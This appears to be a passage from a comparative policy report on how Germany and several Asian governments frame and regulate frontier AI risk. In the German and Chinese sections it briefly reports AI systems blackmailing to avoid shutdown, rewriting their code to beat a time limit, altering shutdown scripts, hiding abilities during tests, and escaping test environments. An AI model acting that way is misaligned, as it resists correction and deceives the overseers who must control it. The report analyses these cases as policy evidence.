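The joint paper, like the present-harm framing, was based on the idea that AI is dangerous in its uses, but the motives behind it were largely industrial. Germany's best hope for a large language model was Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company that had announced about $500 million in funding that month from backers including Bosch and SAP. The digital minister, Volker Wissing, argued that countries wanting to compete at the top level in AI should regulate only its applications. The economics ministry, run by the Green politician Robert Habeck, also supported the paper, and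 his state secretary Franziska Brantner defended it in public. The Greens, a party that had grown out of the movement against nuclear power, thus helped to oppose binding rules on the riskiest AI models.

The three governments also worried that customers would trust European models less if these were exempt from a code. They understood that under Parliament's plan a code would at first bind only the biggest providers, mostly American, so they wanted it to cover all providers.

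Those who locate the danger of AI in its uses can still support regulating models, as the AI Now Institute did when it backed duties on model developers. Germany accepted the finished Act in February 2024. Later that year Aleph Alpha, the company the government had most wanted to protect, gave up competing to build the largest models.

### A question about blackmail

In summer 2025 the Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party and the largest in opposition, sent the government a long list of questions about AI systems that act on their own. The party cited a test in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose a fictional employee's secrets to avoid being shut down, and a Japanese research system that had rewritten its own code to get around a time limit. It asked whether the government was considering a moratorium on AI that can modify itself.

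In its reply *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025), the German federal government (Bundesregierung) did not call the danger imaginary. It said that it had no further information about the blackmail test and that it drew on the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley Park. It left the regulation of models to the EU's AI Act and AI Office, and planned no national rules.

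The AfD's text shows how strongly Germans tended to describe AI risks in terms of present harm. After describing an AI that blackmails people to stay switched on, the party named data protection and privacy as the rights most at risk.

### From Mythos to an institute

In Seoul in May 2024, Germany endorsed a statement in favor of national AI safety institutes, but it took two years to found one. Meanwhile, KIRA's *AI Security Institute* (2025) proposed a scientific body without regulatory powers that would study threats to national security, and the think tank registered its lobbying for the proposal. Antonio Krüger, head of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), complained in DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* that other major AI nations were a step ahead.

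Anthropic's Mythos model, announced in April 2026, drew attention to these proposals. By 16 April the banking association was consulting the finance ministry and other authorities about it, according to Reuters' *German banks examine risks of Anthropic's Mythos with authorities* (2026). The National Security Council, which the government had created under the chancellor the year before, met in secret to review the model. Officials feared catastrophic cyberattacks, according to osna.fm's *German Government Warns Over US AI "Mythos" Potential to Skyrocket Cyberattack Risks*, which relays reporting by the newspaper *Handelsblatt*.

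On 8 June the council decided to create a German AI Safety and Security Institute. The next day the digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said that it would follow the British model (dpa, *Germany to set up national AI safety institute*, 2026). Four days after the decision, the United States blocked foreign use of Anthropic's newest models. The block therefore cannot have caused the decision, but it made it easier to argue for German expertise. In Newswav's *Minister*, the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, describes an AI race and warns that a country unable to shape the technology could very quickly find itself "among the victims".

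The government formally announced the institute on 31 August and based it in Berlin. It began as a "virtual" body with no legal form of its own and drew on staff from two agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the cybersecurity agency, covers "security", and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks, covers "safety".

### Cyberattacks only, or weapons and loss of control?

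The Security Council's decision seems to concern mainly cybersecurity. But according to Pralle and colleagues, the digital ministry has promised to expand the institute's subjects and staff in a second phase, without saying exactly how. Under the August announcement, the institute should also assess AI's opportunities and share security findings with business and civil society.

Several proposals would add weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, as in Britain. The industry association Bitkom, among others, wants research on misuse and loss of control. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut* (2026) complains that the government does not know in enough detail what frontier models can do. Pralle and colleagues would also include specialized models outside the EU's systemic-risk category, such as those that work on genomes.

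The main argument for settling the mandate soon is that developers will hesitate to show the institute their unreleased models if they think it might later become a regulator. The government has said that the institute will not regulate, but its two parent agencies do. The Network Agency enforces the AI Act in Germany, and a developer might fear that the agency would use what the institute learns to ask the European Commission to act. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute share with the two agencies only general findings that identify no developer.

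Funding and pay are also undecided. Proposals range from €60 million to at least €75 million a year, roughly what Britain spends, but German public-sector salaries are low for this kind of expert. Pralle and colleagues recommend a state-owned company, which could be exempted from the pay limits. The government said in July that it could not yet say what the long-term legal form would be.

By late October the institute's capacities were still modest. The BSI had examined the Hugging Face break-in and was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos, but had not tested the model itself. Hesse (2026), in *Bundesregierung*, summarizes the government's answers to two sets of parliamentary questions. Officials expected attackers to exploit known software flaws faster, leaving less time to fix them. They planned up to €250 million for secure, state-controlled AI platforms, but did not plan a separate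 report on the overall risks of generative AI. The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026) reports that, in the answer on AI safety, they also saw a need for more research and supported common safety standards.

### What each party warns about

The parties disagree about AI risk along lines that do not match the usual split between left and right on regulation.

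| Party | Main concerns in 2026 | Framing |
|---|---|---|
| **CDU/CSU and SPD (government)** | Cyberattacks, testing capacity, dependence on foreign technology | Security, reaching into the catastrophic |
| **AfD** | German competitiveness, software flaws that Mythos can find, the institute's tasks | Growth and security; loss of control in 2025 |
| **Greens** | In July, dependence on the US, discrimination and workplace rights; by October, autonomous AI | Present harm, then both |
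| **Die Linke** | Everyday uses of AI, biometric surveillance, weakening of EU rules | Present harm |

Die Linke (the Left) has focused most consistently on present harm. Lemke, Bünger and colleagues (2026) asked parliament in March to take the social risks of AI applications seriously (*Gesellschaftliche Risiken von KI-Anwendungen ernst nehmen*), and the party introduced a separate motion against automated biometric recognition in public places.

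The AfD has been the least consistent party. In summer 2025 it asked about runaway AI and a moratorium, but in June 2026 it introduced a motion for a national push to the top of the digital world (Hausding, 2026, *Anträge zur Künstlichen Intelligenz werden beraten*). By October it was asking about a different risk. *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (Bundestag, 2026) describes a question prompted by Mythos's ability to find weaknesses in existing code quickly. The AfD also asked that month about the new institute's tasks. Given these shifts, the party is probably testing lines of attack on the government, so its questions are poor evidence of what its voters fear.

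The Greens moved the most. In their 2 July motion *Europa zum KI-Standort machen*, Lenhard, Detzer and colleagues (2026) called the American block on Anthropic's models a wake-up call and asked for at least €100 billion in European funding for AI and related technology. They also wanted workers to have a binding say wherever AI directs their work or helps to judge their performance. None of the motion's fifteen demands dealt with loss of control or weapons.

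On 25 September the Greens forced a Bundestag debate on AI regulation. Members of several parties called for more safety and more independence in AI, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026). A photo caption in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Debatte im Bundestag* (2026) adds that several parties' speakers thanked the Greens for raising it. In October the Greens announced an online discussion, "AI out of control?", and at the end of the month they asked for binding safety requirements for powerful and increasingly autonomous systems (Bundestag's *Grüne fordern strengere Sicherheitsvorgaben für KI* (2026)). Three years earlier, a ministry run by the Greens had backed voluntary codes.

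Interest in the catastrophic framing had also reached the governing Christian Democrats. In September Ralph Brinkhaus, who chairs their parliamentary working group on digital policy, was scheduled to join a Berlin panel with KIRA's director and the Green legislator Rebecca Lenhard. In AI & Data Summit's *Panel* (2026), the organizers put a "significant" probability on AI matching or exceeding people at almost all mental tasks between 2030 and 2040, or sooner. Few German politicians would have accepted such an invitation in 2023, though accepting one doesn't commit a politician to the panel's premise.

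### A national law about uses

Germany's law implementing the AI Act, the AI Market Surveillance and Innovation Promotion Act, deals with how people use AI. EU countries had until August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the AI Act, but in late July the German ministries were still negotiating a draft. The Bundestag scheduled its vote for 11 June 2026, three days after the Security Council's decision (Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*). The law makes the Network Agency the central enforcer. Germany's data protection authorities had asked for a leading role in 2024, arguing that they already supervised much of what the AI Act covers, but they lost out to the Network Agency, which businesses find less threatening.

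The Network Agency has no authority over the systemic-risk duties of frontier developers. Much of its future work will concern high-risk uses such as hiring, and the EU has postponed the rules for those uses.

On 10 June the Bundestag's digital committee rejected a motion from Die Linke asking the government to oppose any loosening of the AI Act and any new exceptions for AI in data protection law. Bundestag (2026) records that the CDU/CSU, SPD and AfD voted against it, and the Greens and Die Linke voted for it. German governing parties nearly always vote down opposition motions, so this vote shows little about their convictions. Still, in the same week that the government created an office to study dangerous models, its parties declined to defend existing protections against present harm, which is the opposite of what the usual view of Germany would predict.

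### Why Germany moved when it did

Jasanoff's account, in which Germans accept a warning once a representative body has endorsed it, explains the years before 2026 fairly well but 2026 badly. Before 2026, neither the inquiry commission nor the Ethics Council, both such bodies, endorsed the catastrophic warning, and the government stayed calm. In 2026, an American company demonstrated a dangerous ability, and a small council met behind closed doors and acted within about two months. No commission of unions, churches and industry deliberated about Mythos. This is closer to what Jasanoff would expect of Britain. Her defenders could count the International AI Safety Report, to which Krüger contributed, as the recognized body, but officials were already citing it in July 2025, when they planned nothing new.

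Suspicion of Silicon Valley is easier to find in German documents. Announcing the Greens' October discussion in *Online-Fachgespräch „KI außer Kontrolle?“*, Notz (2026) complains that the big AI companies and their executives dominate the safety debate. He wants politicians to look beyond sales promises and dramatic scenarios and ask which dangers science can reliably identify. Both outside experts he announced were lawyers. Suspicion of the companies was a reason to discount warnings while they came mainly from company executives. After Washington cut off access to American models, it became a reason to build German expertise. Because this suspicion can justify both ignoring the danger and preparing for it, it does not explain the change.

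Industrial interest is a better explanation, at least for the content of policy. In 2023 the government resisted rules that would have bound a German developer. In 2026 it chose an institute that cannot give orders, will look mainly at foreign models, and may help German companies protect their computers. According to Pralle and colleagues, industry associations argued that existing authorities already deal competently with labor law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics, so the institute need not cover them. German business has little objection to the study of catastrophe, but it could lose a good deal from stricter rules on present harm, which it would have to obey. Foreign developers see an advantage too, and OpenAI registered its own lobbying for a German institute in August (OpenAI's *Errichtung eines KI-Sicherheitsinstituts* (2026)).

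Some of the warnings also come from groups with a commercial interest in the response. *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026), from the German AI companies' association KI Bundesverband, calls for an institute to prepare for AI-assisted cyberattacks and for Germany and Europe to build their own AI systems to detect and repel them. But these interests were much the same in 2025, when the government founded no such institute, so they cannot explain the timing.

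Security policy can explain Germany's response to Mythos. Germany has had a federal cybersecurity agency since 1991, and Mythos raised a problem that its staff already understood. People could worry about a machine that finds flaws in banking software without believing that AI might escape human control. KIRA and others had a plan ready, much as the Greens and the SPD had one ready when Fukushima happened. The first mandate was so narrow because cybersecurity officials were the first in government to take up the danger.

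This explanation may apply only to cyberattacks. They fall between the two framings, because criminals already carry them out every day and a large enough one could cripple hospitals or power grids. A German government that fears cyberattacks has not necessarily accepted warnings about engineered viruses or AI that resists being shut down. The institute's second phase will provide better evidence. If the government adds weapons and loss of control to the institute's mandate, and pays for staff who can study them, German receptiveness will have grown beyond the cyber threat that Mythos made visible.

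## How do China, Japan and South Korea treat frontier AI?

Chinese officials described the danger of losing control of AI in a framework published in September 2024, while Germany's government has yet to decide whether its new institute should study it. But China's binding rules mostly concern what AI systems tell the public. South Korea has a law that puts duties on the developers of the largest models without naming any catastrophic risk, and Japan's AI law has no penalties. These differences suggest that there is no single Asian approach to AI, since the three countries are neighbors whose governments have long steered industry.

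### Rules triggered by an audience

China began regulating AI before the EU did, one kind of product at a time. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and several other agencies first issued rules for recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos or news a user sees. These took effect in March 2022, followed by rules on synthetic images, audio and video in January 2023 and on chatbots and other generative AI that August. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) treats control of information as a central goal of all three sets of rules. The rules also contain protections that Western critics of AI would recognize. For example, the algorithm rules protect delivery riders whose work a program schedules.

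Before a company offers the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion, it must file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and pass a security assessment. The chatbot's answers must reflect "core socialist values" and must not encourage anyone to overthrow the state. Under a technical document of February 2024, the company tests for this by assembling at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the chatbot's answers to a sample of them must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, and it may refuse no more than 5 percent of a set that it should answer.

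China's chatbot rules exempt models that a company uses only for research or inside its own business. Its newer rules on companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or lover, require providers to remind people to take a break after two hours and not to obstruct anyone who tries to leave. According to a legal commentary on a University of Cologne blog, a provider also needs a security assessment when it launches a service, changes it substantially, or passes a million registered users or 100,000 active users a month. The strictest duties in Europe and California depend on the amount of computation used to train a model, while China's rules depend mostly on the size and nature of the audience. A company could therefore train the most capable model in the world for its own engineers without triggering either set of Chinese rules.

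| Chinese measure | Year | Binding on developers? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recommendation algorithms** | 2022 | Yes | Public opinion, unfair treatment of users and workers |
| **Synthetic media** | 2023 | Yes | Deception, labels |
| **Generative AI services** | 2023 | Yes | Political content, data, discrimination |
| **Labels on AI-generated content** | 2025 | Yes | Deception |
| **AI article in the Cybersecurity Law** | 2026 | No new duties | Support for AI, better oversight |
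| **Guidelines on AI agents** | 2026 | Guidelines | Security, loss of control in operation |
| **Companion chatbots** | 2026 | Yes | Dependence, protection of minors |
| **AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0** | 2026 | No | All risks, including catastrophe |

### How loss of control entered official Chinese texts

The last document in the table comes from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards under the CAC's guidance. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters story, describes how the committee's wording changed. The first version, in September 2024, said nobody could rule out that a future AI would acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with people for control. The second, a year later, added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and a principle of "preventing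 loss of control". An expert commentary on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the second version contained more than 30 practical measures, such as being able to restore an earlier version of a model.

In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published on 14 September 2026, TC260 writes that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and that people need to watch whether its development will outrun their ability to predict and control it. The committee calls for research into agreed rules for dealing with "catastrophic risks". It no longer treats the danger as purely hypothetical, and a boxed passage describes models that altered a script meant to shut them down, hid their abilities when they noticed they were being tested,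 and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems. The committee cites industry reports and names no company, but the last example matches what OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that summer. The Straits Times reports that a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got past a British AI Security Institute testing barrier in August.

The framework is an official text that clearly adopts the catastrophic framing, as defined here. But it also covers nearly every other risk, from false answers to emotional dependence, and TC260 calls the promotion of innovation the "first priority". Under supply-chain risks, TC260 objects to countries that use technological monopolies and export controls to cut others off from chips and software, a complaint aimed at Washington. It also faults closed models, which most leading American companies sell, because outsiders cannot inspect their safeguards, though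 it admits that users can strip the safeguards from open ones.

Some observers doubt that the language reflects regulators' daily work. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, written after Shanghai's annual AI conference in July, concludes that Chinese authorities still concentrate on information security and politically sensitive content. It expects proposals about loss of control to gain little support, and cooperation against criminals or terrorists who use AI to do better. It adds that Chinese laboratories generally treat safety as a matter of compliance rather than a research priority of their own. The third framework appeared after the conference, so it could be evidence of a change. The more cautious reading is that drafting a principle is easier than changing what thousands of officials check. The binding rules had not changed by the autumn.

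### The scientists who carried the warning

In China, the main people warning of catastrophe were senior academics with good access to the state, whereas in Britain and the United States company executives were among the most prominent. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, returned from Princeton in 2004 to teach at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In 2024 Xi Jinping wrote him a letter praising his work. Yao has joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and other foreign scientists in a series of meetings on catastrophic risk. At one in Beijing in March 2024, the participants proposed "red lines" that no AI should cross, including copying itself without human approval. Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI carried a risk of human extinction.

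Some of these scholars helped found the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research institutes launched in February 2025. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls it China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes of other countries. Carnegie also notes that Beijing began talking more concretely about catastrophic risk while investing heavily in AI to drive economic growth. The network looks more like a way for Chinese experts to talk to foreign ones than like the British institute, because it is not a single government laboratory with its own testers.

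Chinese state bodies do some testing of their own. The newsletter AI Safety in China, from the Beijing organization Concordia AI, reports that a think tank under the industry ministry updated its safety benchmark in February 2026. The new version tests for deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields, as well as content. But state-affiliated experts disagree about how urgent these risks are. The newsletter also describes a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that accepted that humans could lose control of human-level AI but ranked the risk a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term.

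Xi's own words probably matter more than any of these reports. At the Shanghai conference in July 2026, he called for China to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). He then asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. TC260's September framework repeats that sentence almost word for word. This shows how quickly officials in China can adopt the leader's phrasing, and it is a reason not to read the framework as its drafters' independent judgment. MIRI, which wants a global "off switch", collected friendly statements to persuade Americans that an agreement is possible, so its memo leaves out contrary evidence.

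### Does catastrophic language lead to binding duties?

China has so far placed few binding requirements on developers to address catastrophic AI risk. In October 2025 Chinese legislators added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but AI Safety in China notes that it is in a chapter on what the state will support and creates no new obligations for developers. The joint guidelines on AI agents of May 2026 go further. They call on developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, list "operational loss of control" as a risk, and state that users should keep the final decision. Chinese companies have reason to comply because the guidelines come from regulators, but the guidelines lack the filing requirement and minimum test scores that apply to chatbots' political content.

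A general AI law could change how China treats frontier AI. The State Council, China's cabinet, included faster work on such a law in its 2026 agenda, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda*. On 3 November an official of the economic planning agency repeated the promise, but Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) notes that China still had no unified national AI statute. The State Council had listed an AI law in its plans for 2023 and 2024 and dropped it in 2025, so the 2026 agenda is weak evidence that one will pass.

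Technical standards are the more likely route to binding rules on catastrophic risk. The February 2024 test for chatbots came from TC260 too. It was formally only guidance, but it gained force because officials used it to judge companies' filings, and it later became the basis of a national standard. A test for deception or self-copying could become compulsory in the same way, without a new law. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes proposals for eight standards on agents, six of them to be written within one to two years. They mainly cover data leaks and unauthorized use of tools, but they include limits on how far an agent may act alone. If officials start refusing filings because a model resists shutdown, the language on catastrophic risk will have become binding, but nothing published by early December showed that they had done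 so.

The Chinese government can quickly impose rules on its AI companies when it wants to. In October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI-related technologies, including large language models and agents. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but companies would need approval to transfer the technology itself. DeepSeek and MiniMax had by then registered to release models openly and license them abroad. This puts a government check before open release, after which nobody can recall a dangerous model. Officials could use the check to demand safety tests, but the published explanation was about controlling how Chinese technology spreads.

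### "Always under human control"

China's most common phrase about frontier AI is that it should "always remain under human control". The phrase appears in Xi's July speech and in the framework, and China also used it in talks with the United States.

Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Xi and President Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The talks then lapsed until Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue. The Asia Society, in *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, considered it telling that Beijing had presented this as a formal result of the summit while Washington had issued no statement. Roytburg's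 *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington.

The accounts of that visit differ. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) quotes China's summary of the meeting on 24 September, in which Xi says that the two sides can jointly prevent the misuse of AI and must keep it under human control. In the same summary, Trump says that AI "concerns the future of humanity". Hours earlier, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that this was China's position too, and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail. Two days later the governments agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, and the White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).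 After a further meeting in Shenzhen in November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two men had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

"Human control" is easy to agree on because it has at least three meanings. To a general, it may mean that an officer will approve each strike. To a safety researcher, it may mean that developers must be able to shut a model down, which is much harder technically. To the Communist Party, it can also mean that AI should not weaken the authorities' hold on society. The incident channel is more concrete, since a government that receives a call about an escaped agent has to decide what to do, but it requires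 nothing of companies. Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought that the United States and China share a risk but that competition may keep them from acting on it.

Competition also influences how Chinese officials describe the danger. On 13 September the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that Mythos and an OpenAI model could threaten China's critical infrastructure. In November the planning agency said a Chinese model had helped deal with a recent international incident (Sina Finance's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026)). That description fits Hugging Face's use of a model from the Chinese company Z.AI after OpenAI's agents broke in. The agency concluded that AI safety needs common standards, but its example also promoted Chinese models.

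### South Korea's compute threshold

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. It was one of the first comprehensive AI laws in the world, and parts of it resemble the EU's.

South Korea requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Systems in fields such as medicine, hiring, lending, drinking water and nuclear safety count as "high-impact", and their operators must manage risks, explain results and keep a person in charge. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. Developers of very large models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a system for monitoring and responding to accidents, and report to the science ministry.

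A government decree sets the threshold for these last duties at 10^26 FLOP of training computation. This matches California's threshold, is much higher than the EU's, and would exempt GPT-5. To be covered, a model must also use the most advanced techniques and pose a broad and serious risk to life, safety or basic rights. When the law took effect, no Korean model came close to the threshold, so the duties that most resemble frontier regulation applied to no domestic company and to few, if any, foreign ones. Newer American models may well have crossed the threshold since.

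Korean legislators left out the EU's strongest tools. The Act bans no uses of AI, and its largest fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), a tiny fraction of what the EU can charge a frontier developer. A developer that neglects its safety duties risks a fine only if it then ignores an order to correct the problem. The ministry also promised not to impose fines for at least a year and to investigate only serious cases in the meantime, so no company should have paid one by the end of 2026. Civil society groups complained that the Act gave people harmed by AI hardly any rights, and start-ups complained that its definitions were too vague to follow.

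Much of the Act promotes the AI industry rather than managing risk. Its full title lists AI development before trust, and many of its articles provide support for data centers, training data and small firms. President Lee Jae-myung wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, and in 2025 the government chose five teams to build domestic models with public support. As with K-REACH, legislators adapted a European structure to an export economy.

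South Korean politicians know of the warnings about catastrophic AI risk. In May 2024 they hosted the successor to the Bletchley Park summit, and ministers there signed a statement about models that might evade human oversight or replicate on their own. South Korea founded a safety institute that November. The Act, passed a month later, mentions none of these dangers. The Korean public had been alarmed by other AI harms. In 2021 a chatbot called Iruda insulted minorities, and the privacy regulator fined its maker for training it on people's private messages. In August 2024 journalists exposed chat groups that shared fake pornographic images of students and teachers. Within about a month the Assembly had made it a crime even to view such images. This strongly supports the view that scandals drive rules, and suggests why the rules were about present harm.

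### Japan's law without penalties

Japan's AI Promotion Act, passed in May 2025, is legally the weakest of the three countries' measures, although Hofstede's scores suggest Japan should have the firmest rules. The Act set up a headquarters under the prime minister, ordered a national plan, and asked companies to cooperate with government policy. Officials may investigate cases where AI has violated people's rights and then give advice, but they cannot fine anyone under the Act. Criminal law, privacy law and industry-specific rules still apply.

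In its summary of the bill, the government gave two reasons for it: Japan was behind in developing and using AI, and many people were anxious about the technology. On the first point, a government survey found that about 27 percent of Japanese had used generative AI in the 2024 fiscal year, compared with 69 percent of Americans and 81 percent of Chinese. On the second, ministers accepted that the public was worried and responded with a law without penalties, hoping that people who trusted AI would use it more.

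China has the strictest law of the three countries, followed by South Korea and then Japan, which is the reverse of their order on Hofstede's scores for uncertainty avoidance. Japan puts most of the detail in guidance. The *AI Guidelines for Business*, which two ministries published in 2024 and have since revised, contain well over a hundred pages of advice for developers, providers and users, including appendices. Hofstede's scores may still fit Japan, because a society that dislikes ambiguity may want to know exactly what is expected of it without caring whether the instructions are in a statute. The Japanese expert who told Schwab and colleagues that companies read ministry guidance as an order supports this reading. But if both a strict law and a voluntary guideline count as evidence of uncertainty avoidance, the score no longer predicts anything about regulation.

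Guidance also works best on companies that depend on the ministries for licenses, contracts and goodwill. The most capable models used in Japan come from American firms, which depend much less on the ministries. In January 2026, after users of the chatbot Grok made sexualized images of real people, the Japanese government asked its owner to fix the problem and said it would consider legal steps if nothing changed. Regulators in several other countries were threatening penalties over the same images, so it is unclear how much the Japanese request achieved.

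Japan has named catastrophic AI risks more readily abroad than at home. As chair of the G7 group of rich democracies in 2023, it led the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The risks listed in the code include help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking, and models that copy themselves or train other models. Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, soon after Britain and the United States. The institute does testing and advisory work. It has a few dozen staff, drawn largely from ministries and public agencies, and is much smaller than the British one.

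After Fukushima, Japan separated nuclear regulation from promotion, but it has not done the same for AI. A commission appointed by parliament found in 2012 that the plant's operator and its regulators had colluded. The safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Japan then created an independent regulator. For AI, one headquarters both promotes the technology and oversees the guidance, and the safety institute sits inside an agency that answers to the same economy ministry. Officials can fairly say that industry has less reason to capture a body that only tests and advises and cannot grant licenses. Still, if Fukushima had left a general habit of caution, one would expect Japan to separate promoters from inspectors in AI too.

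### India, Singapore and the AI Act's other readers

India published governance guidelines in November 2025 that list loss of control among the risks, put innovation ahead of restraint and propose no general AI law. Its binding rules are about deepfakes, and since February 2026 they have required platforms to label synthetic media and remove unlawful content within three hours of an order. Singapore, a small state with no frontier developer, has made itself a meeting place for debate about catastrophic AI risk. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a separate section on assessing the risk of loss of control. Singapore has no general AI law either, and companies use its testing tools and frameworks voluntarily. In September 2026 it was considering an invitation to join a China-led AI body.

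Some Asian governments have taken up weaker versions of the EU's model. Vietnam adopted a law in December 2025 that sorts AI systems by risk, as the EU does. That same month, Taiwan passed a basic act that sets out principles but imposes no penalties on developers. No government in the region has copied the EU's unusual approach of tying a list of catastrophic risks to duties that a regulator can enforce with large fines.

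| | Where official texts mention catastrophic risk | What binds developers of large models | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **China** | Leader's speeches, safety framework | Filing, content tests and labels for public services | Fines, suspension of service |
| **South Korea** | Summit statements, not the AI law | Risk management above 10^26 FLOP | Up to 30 million won, with a grace period |
| **Japan** | G7 code of conduct | A duty to cooperate | None under the AI law |
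| **India** | Governance guidelines | Labels and removal of unlawful content, mainly for platforms | Loss of legal protection for platforms |
| **Singapore** | Research agenda | No general duties | None specific to AI |

Japan and South Korea mention catastrophe mostly in texts written with or for foreigners, and very little in the laws their own companies must obey.

### Growth, trade and security

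The governments of China, Japan and South Korea all want AI to make their countries richer, and they say so more openly than European governments do. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, contrasts the West, which presents AI as a risk to contain, with China, whose 2017 plan presents it as part of a national mission. This contrast explains differences in tone much better than differences in law, because China had binding rules on algorithms and chatbots while the United States had none at the federal level. South Korea and Japan also share a development goal but chose different kinds of law. At most, the goal explains why none of the three has imposed a costly duty on its leading developers to guard against a danger that has not yet killed anyone.

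A state that leads industry has less need for statutes because it can get companies to do what it wants through funding, licenses and personal contact. This describes Japan well, and also China, where laboratories cannot ignore a TC260 document just because it is called a framework. But closeness between state and industry creates a conflict of interest. In South Korea, the ministry that enforces the AI Basic Act also funds national models.

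Trade ties especially help to explain South Korea's law, which combines European categories with very small fines. South Korean firms sell to Europe and gain from familiar categories, while the government needs good relations with Washington. In a joint statement of November 2025, South Korea promised that its rules on digital services would not discriminate against American companies. Domestic start-ups were also asking for lenience.

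Security concerns best explain why China's language hardened in 2026. Mythos, the American restrictions on it and the escapes in July all came before Xi's speech and the third framework, and officials such as Chen spoke of foreign models as a threat to the country. But these concerns do not explain the earlier steps. TC260 described a self-aware AI seeking power in 2024, before any such incident had happened, and scientists had been making the argument even earlier. Alarm about American models also does not naturally lead to restraint of Chinese ones. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as seeing AI as powerful but governable, and people who believe that usually want more of it under firmer management.

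### Are Asians simply more at ease with machines?

A popular explanation is that East Asians fear machines less than Westerners do. The usual version is that the Japanese grew up with the friendly robot Astro Boy and with Shinto, a religion in which objects can have spirits, while Westerners grew up with Frankenstein and the Terminator. If so, warnings about AI turning on humanity would sound more natural to Westerners than to the Japanese.

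The evidence that the Japanese are unusually fond of robots is poor. Christoph Bartneck and colleagues compared attitudes to robots in seven countries in 2007, expecting the Japanese to be the most favorable. Japanese participants were not especially positive, and the Americans were the least negative. Many participants came from online communities of robot owners, so the result is weak evidence about whole populations, but the stereotype should have shown up in that group if anywhere. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson, in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2018), shows that much of Japan's supposed love of robots comes from government and corporate campaigns, which offer machines as a way to care for the old without admitting more immigrants. If so, policy partly created the enthusiasm, so the enthusiasm cannot be the cause of the policy.

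Critics also object to the idea itself. In the 1990s David Morley and Kevin Robins coined the term "techno-orientalism" for the Western habit of imagining Asians as half-mechanical people who are comfortable with technology and have little feeling. An explanation in these terms also treats Japan, South Korea and China as one culture, though each has made a different kind of law. It excuses decision makers as well. When the chairman of the Fukushima commission blamed the accident partly on ingrained Japanese habits such as reflexive obedience, the political scientist Gerald Curtis replied that blaming culture meant nobody was responsible.

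China is the hardest case for the theory. Its officials wrote about an AI that becomes self-aware, copies itself and struggles with humans for power, a scenario closer to science fiction than anything in the EU's AI Act.
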